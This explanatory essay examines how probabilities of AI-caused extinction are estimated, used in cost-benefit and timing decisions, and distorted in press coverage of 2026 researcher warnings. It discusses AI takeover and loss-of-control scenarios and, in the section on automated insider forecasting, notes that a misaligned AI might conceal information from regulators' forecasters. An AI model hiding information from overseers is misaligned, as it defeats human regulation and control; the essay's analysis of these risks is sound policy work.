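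Very wide ranges can also prevent people from learning from new evidence. If the evidence is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, a range of 0.1% to 20% becomes about 0.2% to 33%. A range of 0% to 100% stays the same after any evidence short of proof.

Lohn acknowledges that his method still requires experts to quantify the unknowable, and that its results depend on how analysts combine the answers. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and assign the rest to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32% and their Plausibility is 100%. If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to there being no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 4.2% for both measures, while another gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. An analyst could therefore get very different results from similar opinions, even with correct arithmetic.

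The range in the example covers only the size of the risk, but the effect of the pause is uncertain too. Narayanan and Kapoor's concerns about restrictions suggest that a pause could raise the probability of catastrophe instead of halving it. If it raised a 20% probability by a tenth, the pause would cost $1 trillion and also add $2 trillion in expected losses. Even knowing that the probability was exactly 20% would therefore not settle whether to pause, and research into the policy's effects could be more valuable than a better estimate of p(doom).

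### Which uses survive

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is sound when a single probability of extinction is the main justification for a costly restriction. Past cases, theory and track records can't show that 10% is more accurate than 1%, yet the pause in the example would be worthwhile at 10% and not at 1%. Averaging survey answers doesn't solve this problem. A government that wants a pause has to defend its reasons for expecting a catastrophe and for thinking that a pause would help, rather than rely on the number.

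The objection doesn't justify treating the risk as zero or negligible, because a low figure needs evidence too. The estimates can still support a policy whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks at every probability in a credible range, provided its supporters explain why they chose that range and what they expect the policy to achieve.

Probabilities also help show why people disagree. If two researchers each estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without a particular safeguard, they can see whether they disagree about how great the danger is or how well the safeguard works. This works even if all four estimates are inaccurate, because the purpose is to compare the researchers' reasoning.

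Narayanan and Kapoor do support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where forecasters can build up a relevant record, but they warn that the outcome must be worth predicting. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it had little relevance to policy. They would prefer forecasts of changes in the labour market or military spending on AI, which are harder to define but closer to what governments have to decide.

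## What a given probability implies for decisions

Before paying for a precaution against an AI catastrophe, a government needs to know how much the precaution would lower the probability. A programme that leaves a 10% risk of extinction at 10% is worthless. One that lowers the risk from 1% to 0.9% has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving everyone alive today, about 8.2 billion people, and otherwise saves nobody. In expectation, it saves about 8.2 million lives.

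The total risk still limits how much a precaution can reduce it. Someone who puts the total at 0.05% can't consistently believe that any programme would lower it by 0.1 percentage points.

### What a small reduction is worth

US agencies judge safety rules by the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). At that price, reducing everyone's risk of death by one in 1,000 would save 8.2 million expected lives worldwide, worth about $116 trillion, or roughly a year's output of the world economy. The price reflects American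 incomes, so the world would not pay that much. In the United States alone, with 340 million people, the same reduction would save 340,000 expected lives, worth $4.8 trillion.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They estimate that the package would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. They value that reduction at $646 billion, using the lowest official value of a life at the time ($7 million) and discounting the benefit by 7% a year for a decade. About 80% of the life-years saved would be those of Americans already alive, so the benefit would exceed the cost even if future generations were given no weight.

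The weak point of the argument is the 0.1-point reduction, which Shulman and Thornley defend only as plausible. They ask the reader to imagine 1,000 versions of our world and agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one. On their cautious assumptions, the package is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by at least about 0.062 points. But the AI safety and governance work in the package would cost at most $10 billion, and a reduction of only 0.0015 points would justify that cost.

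The value of reducing the risk also depends on when the catastrophe would happen. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies the same method to the 2022 tournament, in which superforecasters put extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38%. Removing a tenth of that risk would save about 129,000 expected American lives, worth $1.8 trillion at the current official value of a life. If the deaths would otherwise occur in 50 years, discounting reduces this to about $420 billion at 3% a year and $62 billion at 7%.

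### The probability at which a precaution pays

Suppose a precaution costs C and removes a fraction e of the risk of an event that would cause a loss L. It is worth taking if the probability of the event is higher than

p = C / (e × L)

If every American life is valued at $14.2 million, L is about $4,800 trillion for an event that kills everyone. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical American policies, without discounting.

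| Policy | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even probability | Worth it at 0.1%? | At 1%? | At 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | $10 billion | 1% | 0.02% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Licensing and inspection | $1 trillion | 5% | 0.4% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Long pause | $20 trillion | 10% | 4% | No | No | Yes |
| Badly enforced ban | $1 trillion | 0.1% | 21% | No | No | No |

Disagreement over whether the risk is 0.1% or 10% therefore matters only for licensing and the pause. An error in e matters as much as an error in the probability, because halving e doubles the break-even point. Forecasters have published hundreds of estimates of the total risk but very few of how much a particular policy would reduce it.

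A policy can pass this test and still be a poor use of money. At a 1% risk, the research would save a life somewhere in the world for about every $12,000 spent, and the licensing would save one for every $244,000. The most effective global health charities save a life for roughly $5,000, though they could not spend $1 trillion at that rate.

### Risks that regulators tolerate

Another way to judge a probability is to compare it with the risks that regulators accept elsewhere. The US Army Corps of Engineers wants the person most at risk from an existing dam to face less than a one in 10,000 chance of being killed by it each year. The Federal Aviation Administration requires each failure condition that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The agency assumes there are about 100 such conditions, which implies a limit of about one disaster in ten million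 flight hours. For a passenger who flies 50 hours a year, that is an annual risk of one in 200,000. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goal for people living next to a reactor works out at about one prompt death per two million people a year.

A 10% risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100, spread evenly over the years, gives each person about a one in 700 chance of dying from it each year. That is 14 times the limit for dams and nearly 3,000 times the nuclear goal. A 1% risk by 2100 is about one in 7,400 a year, slightly above the dam limit. A 0.1% risk is about one in 74,000 a year, which would be acceptable for a dam but not for a reactor or an airliner.

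The comparison shows how much danger governments normally allow, but it is flawed in several ways. Engineers base their figures on tests and records of failed parts, while the AI figures are mostly judgment. Regulators also set limits for a single dam or aircraft, and if one fails, nearly everyone survives and can learn from the failure. They demand lower probabilities for larger accidents. The US Bureau of Reclamation's guideline for a dam is 0.001 expected deaths a year, so a failure that would kill 100 people should happen less than once in 100,000 years. For an accident that would kill 8.2 billion people, the same guideline would require a probability of about one in eight trillion a year, which nobody could demonstrate for any technology. The limits also depend on what safety costs and how much the public benefits. People might reasonably accept more risk from a technology that cured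 most diseases than from a dam.

### Pascal's mugging

Some people distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by an enormous loss. In Pascal's mugging, for example, a stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic to save ten trillion lives. Even if the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion, the expected benefit is 10,000 lives, so a person who decides by multiplying should pay. If the person thinks the chance is lower, the stranger can promise to save more lives. Some arguments about extinction have this form. If the future could contain a million trillion people, lowering the risk by one part in a trillion would save a million expected lives, and almost any sacrifice would seem justified.

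A 1% chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths among people now alive, about as many as in the Second World War. The number of possible victims is the present population, so nobody can inflate it. People already act on probabilities below 1%, for example when they insure their homes against fire.

One person's effect on the risk can be tiny even when the total risk is not. One researcher's career might lower the probability of extinction by one in ten million. But if thousands of such careers together lower it by 0.1 percentage points, each is a small share of a substantial effort, as a vote is in an election. This differs from Pascal's mugging, where the mugger's promise is not part of any effort that is likely to work.

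This answer assumes a probability of about 1%, which may be far too high. If the true figure is 0.01%, even the research programme in the table fails the test. In general, the most alarming estimates are also likely to be exaggerated. Suppose officials compare 20 dangers that each have a 0.1% probability, using estimates that are often ten times too high or too low. Their highest estimate will probably be 1% or more, and they will spend most on the danger they have overestimated most. A government can reduce this error by moving poorly supported estimates towards a base rate before comparing them, although people also disagree about the base rate for AI.

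### Jones on growth and extinction

Precautions are only half of the decision, because AI may also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g of 10% a year but has a constant annual chance δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

v = g / δ

where v is the value of a year of life, in years of average consumption. In the United States v is about 6, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and Jones puts annual consumption at $40,000. If δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so people should use the AI until they are rich enough for v to reach 10. If δ is 2%, the right-hand side is 5, and they should never start. Jones made up both values of δ for illustration, but they show how a small change in the risk can reverse the decision.

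How long people should run the AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With δ at 1% and γ at 1, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a 33% chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have faced a 4% chance of extinction.

Jones then considers a single gamble in which the AI either kills everyone at once or is safe forever. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting.

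| γ | Growth of 10% a year | The same growth, and AI halves mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, and AI halves mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, wellbeing has a ceiling, so even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify a much larger risk because the gain and the possible loss are both years of life. Someone who puts the risk at 10% and γ at 2 should therefore reject an AI that only brings wealth and accept one that also raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

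Jones acknowledges that the gamble leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends the model to allow pauses for safety work and to include economic growth from sources other than AI. Both additions weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

### Jones on how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much to spend on safety. He starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In his main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time, money can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for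 the decade, even if people care only about themselves.

The best spending level falls to 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 0.5%, and to zero if it is 0.1%. Spending is worthwhile only if the first dollar buys more than a dollar's worth of safety. By Jones's approximation, that dollar buys about $3 worth at a 1% risk and 30 cents' worth at 0.1%. To allow for uncertainty, he also ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of values for the other quantities. The best spending level averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%.

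These results depend heavily on how much spending reduces the risk, and Jones has no data on that. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk instead of half, the best level of spending drops from 15.8% to 7.2% of GDP. The model also doesn't limit how quickly a country could put the money to good use. One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, and there may not be enough trained researchers to spend even a tenth of that well. Still, his two papers are consistent, because someone who puts the risk at 1% could support building advanced AI on the grounds that the gains exceed the danger, and also think that society spends far too little on making it safe.

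### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that advanced AI might cure. A precaution that lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves as many expected lives as the world loses in seven weeks. If safe AI would end nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would have to lower the risk by about 0.76 percentage points to save more expected lives than would be lost during the delay.

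Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, builds on this comparison. He considers only people now alive and compares AI to risky surgery for a fatal disease. Without superintelligence they have about 40 years left on average. If it kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would therefore raise average life expectancy if the probability x that it kills everyone satisfies

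(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. The 97% is where average lifespans break even, and Bostrom doesn't recommend accepting such a risk. Someone who considered 1,400 years only twice as good as 40 would accept at most 50%.

The more useful question is how long to wait while researchers make AI safer. In Bostrom's basic model, developers should launch when the risk has fallen to

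p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ the rate after a successful one, and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. He sets m₀ at 2.5%, because a constant death rate of 2.5% gives a life expectancy of 40 years. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about eight months, when it is still 18.6%.

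That value of m₀ overstates how many people would die during the wait. Most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of that period, and only about 0.76% of humanity dies each year now. If m₀ is 0.76%, developers should wait about 11 years, until the risk is 6%. The right wait is somewhat shorter, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age.

In his more elaborate models, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after advanced AI exists, when researchers can test the real system. The best plan is often to develop it quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that a pause could backfire: development might move to less careful countries or to the military, computing power might accumulate and cause a sudden jump afterwards, or a temporary ban might become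 permanent. He worries least about a pause in which a leading company uses up its own lead, because it ends when a rival catches up.

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström rejects the conclusion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and calls such support for faster AI development abhorrent in present circumstances. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper expected people to quote its calculation as if it settled policy. Bostrom, apparently, replied that he would not endorse the paper's viewpoint all things considered, but that it could be part of a more complex view. Counting future generations would favour longer delays, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing, while a few years' wait would do them very little harm.

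### When high risk lowers the value of safety

Future generations don't always strengthen the case for reducing risk, however. David Thorstad, the critic of high risk estimates, argues in *High risk, low reward* that someone who believes the danger is great should often value reducing it less. Suppose every century of human life has the value v, and every century has the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future after this century's risk is then

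v(1 − r) / r

If r, the risk of extinction per century, is 20%, the future is worth four centuries of human life, because humanity will probably die out soon anyway. If r is 0.1%, the future is worth nearly 1,000 centuries. Lowering this century's risk by 0.05 percentage points is therefore worth about three months of human life when r is 20% and 50 years when r is 0.1%.

The argument changes if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries and 0.1% in every later one. By Thorstad's calculation, removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries, the same reduction is worth less than half a century. He doubts the danger will end soon, since future technologies will probably be more destructive than present ones.

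Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself might end the dangerous period by helping humanity manage other risks, which matters a great deal here. *Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that people should not be very confident either way about whether humanity will survive for a billion years. Even a 10% credence in the two-century version makes the same reduction worth at least 1.6 centuries. Thorstad's argument is strongest against claims that reducing extinction risk is astronomically more important than anything else. It does not affect the calculations above that count only people now alive, whose lives are worth saving whatever happens in later centuries.

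### Waiting in order to learn

A government can put off deciding whether to deploy an AI system until it knows more about the risk. Suppose deployment would bring benefits of $50 trillion, a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion, and the risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The average risk is 5.05%, so deploying now has an expected value of −$0.5 trillion, slightly worse than never deploying. But if a year of testing costs $1 trillion and reveals the true risk, the government can test first and deploy only if the risk is 0.1%. That plan has an expected value of about $23.5 trillion.

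Real tests give only partial evidence of a system's risk. Bostrom models a test in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 5%, three passes in a row lower the estimate from 27.5% to about 11%. The same test does little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. It is useful only if developers are willing to let a failure delay the launch, so Bostrom recommends deciding in advance how to respond to each result instead of fixing a launch date.

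Waiting is most valuable when going ahead could cause irreversible harm, such as extinction, because a government can still end a pause later. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms can't be undone. Waiting is less valuable if the pause is likely to become permanent, or if people whom AI would have saved die during it.

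### Forecasts as a trigger for regulation

One proposal would make the response to new information automatic. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that a government agency or an outside body run several AI forecasters with read-only access to the leading companies' code, training runs and research notes. The forecasters would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1 to 12 months if a company went ahead with its plans. In his example, they estimate the probability that a new model released without extra biological safeguards will contribute to an incident that kills at least a million people within a year. If the probability passed a set level, the company would have to pause. It could resume once the estimated probability of disaster if it resumed had stayed below that level for a fixed period.

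Many existing proposals impose safeguards when a model demonstrates a dangerous ability. Abaluck argues that this may be too late, because nobody may have measured the ability that matters. He would require the forecasters to first prove accurate on frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results, and would use human superforecasters alongside them until they did.

He doesn't specify a trigger level, apart from saying that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would demand immediate action. The threshold formula suggests that 10% is far too high. If a one-year pause would cost the United States $1 trillion and halve the risk, it would be worthwhile at a probability of extinction of about 0.04%. For a disaster that killed a million Americans, the same pause would break even at 14%, so it would be a mistake to use a single trigger level for every kind of disaster.

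A low trigger would also be sensitive to noise, since leading AI models' forecasts of the same catastrophe can differ fivefold. Companies would have a reason to hide information from the forecasters, and so might a misaligned AI. Abaluck proposes audits and criminal penalties for concealment by companies, but accepts that nobody can entirely prevent concealment by AI systems. He also concedes that regulators would learn more from forecasts of how much each possible rule would change the risk. For example, stopping one company would achieve little if a rival's system would cause the same disaster a few months later.

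## How to state such a probability to the public and to governments

Most people, and many officials, first see a probability of catastrophe in a post or a headline rather than a research report. In September 2026, an exchange between two AI researchers about one such estimate drew a great deal of attention, and several news outlets changed the estimate's meaning when they reported it.

### The September 2026 warnings

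On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. In a post on X explaining why, he wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes his post and former colleagues' replies. Coxon gave no probability. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct, put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade", and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also leads a research team there, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad "could happen in the next few years".

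Hubinger also called the risk from existing models "low", according to GDN Online, which means he expects most of the danger to come from systems that nobody has built yet. He did not spell out how those systems might kill everyone.

Other researchers' responses conflicted less than they seemed to. Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, in which case "most people could die" (quoted in Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). The computer scientist Cal Newport argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligent AI. Christiano's forecast applies only if superintelligence is built, and Newport denies that it will be, so a reader could accept both views and conclude that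 the overall risk is low.

Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon had named no project to stop, no law to pass and no specific wrongdoing. She thought his post more likely to create anxiety than change, though she credited him for giving up his Anthropic shares. A probability would not have answered her complaint, because a legislator can't work out what to do from a figure like the one Hubinger gave.

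### What changed in the retelling

The first error in the coverage was the deadline. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* kept the figure in its headline but left out the decade. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, attached Hubinger's number to Coxon's name and Coxon's date, although the article attributes each remark correctly. Shendruk also replaced Hubinger's date with Coxon's. If Hubinger's 10% were spread evenly over the decade, the chance of extinction by the end of 2030 would be about 4.4%. His figure for that period is probably lower, since he thinks the risk is low at present.

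Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, changed Hubinger's "more than 10%" to "10%" and added a condition Hubinger had not attached, "without proper safeguards". The first change is minor, though "more than 10%" has no upper limit and someone who believes 60% could honestly say it. The second change turns an overall forecast into a conditional one, which makes the risk sound manageable because companies could add the safeguards.

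Some retellings changed who was speaking, what they meant or how many people they reached. Briefly's *Shut It Down* describes Hubinger as a former employee, which makes his remark sound like another resignation letter, although he was in charge of the work when he made it. Forlini's headline presents extinction by 2030 as Coxon's own claim, but the sentence it was based on described what people in the industry believe. Newport's first reaction, *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People*, presented a warning as a threat. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people, but Axios counted 110 million views, and one person can account for several.

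An accurate figure can also mislead when it is compared with the answer to a different question. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, observes that Hubinger's estimate is close to the 10% that the typical AI researcher gave in 2022 for losing control of advanced AI. But that survey question had no deadline, and it counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. A researcher who answers 10% to that question might give 1% for extinction within ten years. The comparison therefore makes Hubinger look typical of his field, though he may be far more worried than most researchers in it.

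### What other well-known people have said

Articles about p(doom) often list famous people's figures side by side, but the figures have little in common when checked against the wording closest to the source.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | AI systems "take over" | None | 2025 |
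| Geoffrey Hinton | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | Undated |
| Geoffrey Hinton | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | None | November 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 2025 |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | Not specified | None | Undated |
| Yann LeCun | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Not specified | None | Undated |
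| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.99% | Not specified | None | Undated |

Hinton's entries come from three conversations. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him on a takeover, and Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports the 20-year figure. Kennedy (2026), in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, asked him about extermination. If Greenblatt's guess about how often a takeover would end in extinction is right, Hinton's 10% to 20% chance of a takeover would imply only a 2.5% to 5% chance of extinction.

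Scribner says Hinton restated the 10% to 20% figure in August 2026, citing an interview on CNN. But in the transcript (CNN, 2026), the interviewer read him the figure, as a chance that AI "will wipe out humanity", and asked whether he had changed his mind. Hinton neither repeated nor withdrew it. He called such numbers guesses and said the idea of building AI systems that care more about people than about themselves had recently made him "a little less scared". His answer was therefore more reassuring than the figure attributed to him.

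Amodei's 25% has been distorted the most in repetition. He told Axios in 2025 that things might go "really, really badly", which could include a dictatorship or a devastating engineered plague. Scribner's "catastrophic outcome" is a fair paraphrase. But Shendruk defines p(doom) as human extinction and then lists Amodei at 10% to 25%, and the Forecasting Research Institute also cites the 25% as a chance of extinction, a reading that nothing in his original phrase supports. Musk's estimate is harder to check because Scribner gives around 20%, Shendruk gives 10% to 30%, and neither specifies what he was predicting.

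LeCun ranks AI below nuclear weapons as a risk instead of giving a probability. Whether that ranking is right depends on the event. The superforecasters of 2022 also thought AI was less likely than nuclear weapons to kill a tenth of humanity, but they thought it was more likely to cause extinction.

### Words in place of numbers

Phrases such as "unlikely" or "a real possibility", which an official who distrusts these figures might prefer when describing the risk of extinction, can mean very different probabilities to different people. Intelligence agencies learned this long ago. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst who had helped to write it, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, and was surprised that a State Department official had taken it to mean much less. When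 he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what probability they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent's remedy, in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, was a fixed scale that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. Other organizations have since adopted their own scales, which don't all use the same name for a 10% risk. Even the same name can cover different ranges on different scales.

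| Scale | Term that covers 10% | Range of that term |
|---|---|---|
| Sherman Kent, 1964 | "Almost certainly not" | About 2% to 12% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | "Very unlikely" | 0% to 10% |
| US intelligence agencies | "Very unlikely" | 5% to 20% |
| UK intelligence agencies | "Highly unlikely" | 10% to 20% |

All four terms are defensible descriptions of the probability alone, but they would be seriously misleading about a 10% chance that everyone dies. People use words like "unlikely" partly to tell others not to worry, and Hubinger's estimate, if right, is a reason to worry. Hinton's "significant chance" conveys that the danger deserves attention, but it could mean 1% or 40%.

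Publishing a scale doesn't ensure that readers follow it. David Budescu and colleagues (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from the climate panel's reports and asked what probabilities the terms conveyed. The volunteers' answers were much closer to 50% than the panel intended, even when they could consult the panel's definitions. They put "very likely", which the panel reserves for at least 90%, far lower, and put "very unlikely" too high. In 2014 Budescu's team reported the same pattern among more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)".

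This is good evidence for putting the number next to the word, but doing so solves only part of the problem for AI, because verbal scales were not designed for tiny probabilities. The climate panel's lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0% to 1%, so the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by AI and an estimate of one in a billion would get the same label.

### Percentages, frequencies and comparisons

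Numbers can also mislead, because their wording affects how people judge a risk. Paul Slovic and colleagues (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient from a mental hospital. 21% refused when they read that patients like him had a 20% chance of committing violence, but 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would do so. The statements are equivalent, but the second makes people picture the violent patients. In a 1997 experiment by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated cancer as riskier when told that it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second death rate is nearly twice as high.

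Doctors often recommend frequencies because patients find them easier to reason with. For an event that can happen only once, a frequency requires an imaginary class of cases, such as 100 worlds like ours, ten of which end in catastrophe. This is a reasonable way to explain a credence, but it may suggest that someone has counted the worlds. Worse, it can lead people to read a 10% chance of extinction as a prediction that 10% of people will die. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues (2005) found the same kind of mistake when they asked people in five cities what a 30% chance of rain tomorrow meant. Many, especially in Europe, thought it would rain for 30% of the time or over 30% of the area. The danger is greater in this field than in most because the usual threshold for a global catastrophe is also 10% of humanity. Writing the threshold as "more than a tenth of humanity" distinguishes the size of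 the disaster from its probability.

Comparisons with familiar risks have an even stronger effect. In the tournament researchers' experiment, college graduates who saw the odds of other rare events gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower than graduates who did not, a gap as wide as that between 5% and one in 20 million. The facts about AI were the same for both groups, so they can't both have been expressing a settled belief. The experiment tested how people produce a number, not how they understand one they are given, but it suggests that comparisons need to be chosen carefully. A 1% risk from AI looks huge beside the odds of a lightning strike, which may lead people to give a much lower estimate, but it looks negligible beside the odds of a coin toss.

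Axios asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-10 chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe. The comparison explains well why the public was alarmed by a figure that AI researchers may treat as shorthand for deep uncertainty. But it leaves out that Boeing would have test data and that passengers could decide not to fly.

A fair comparison of risks covers the same period and the same people. About 0.76% of humanity dies each year from all causes. Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over the decade, adds about 1.05% a year, so if he is right, AI has more than doubled the average person's chance of dying in a given year. By contrast, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* quotes a blogger who puts extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6%, then within a few lines restates this as odds of "one in fifty" and calls it much likelier to kill the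 reader than a car accident. The restatement lowers the probability from 2.6%, or about one in 38, to 2%, and broadens the event to include a world that is merely "no longer in humanity's hands".

### How audiences respond

A short event can change people's estimates substantially. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on the case for expecting AI to cause human extinction, followed by a longer conversation in which the physicist Greg Kestin raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed surveys both before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, reports that the respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

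That rise looks larger than it was because respondents chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Most respondents (61%) did not change their answer, and the mean rose by about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Respondents also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so their answers are not forecasts of what will actually happen.

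Familiarity with the subject made a big difference. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers' confidence in their answers also rose the most. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Still, the newcomers' shift contrasts sharply with the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which sceptics barely changed their estimates after weeks of study. People who don't yet have an estimate of their own seem to be the ones whom someone else's estimate or argument can shift.

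National polls after Coxon's resignation found widespread concern. Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, and 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, while 20% saw a "significant" risk and 26% a "moderate" one (Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). A CBS poll published on 18 September found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it (CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*).

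The Politico answers are ambiguous in a way Kent would have recognised. "Almost certain" describes a probability, but "moderate" might describe a probability, a degree of harm or a level of worry. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% could reasonably tick "significant" because the stakes are so high. The poll is good evidence that many Americans take the danger seriously, but its results can't be converted into a public p(doom).

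These polls also don't show how much the September warnings changed opinion, because none of the pollsters had asked the same people the same question beforehand. Americans were already uneasy. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found in August that half said they were worried about AI and 59% wanted strict regulation. Gallup found earlier in 2026 that 79% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

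Shendruk worries instead that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now, such as fraud and sexual blackmail with fake images. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. The AP-NORC poll of autumn 2026 fits this result. About eight in ten Americans wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

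The experiments measured what individuals felt just after reading a headline. Extinction could still crowd out other subjects on a newspaper's front page or in a parliament's timetable, because room there is limited in a way that a person's capacity for worry is not.

### How official reports handle uncertainty

The International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts write for governments under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives no probability of extinction. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that experts disagreed about loss of control. Some thought it implausible, some likely, and some a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition separates what current systems can do from what later ones might do.

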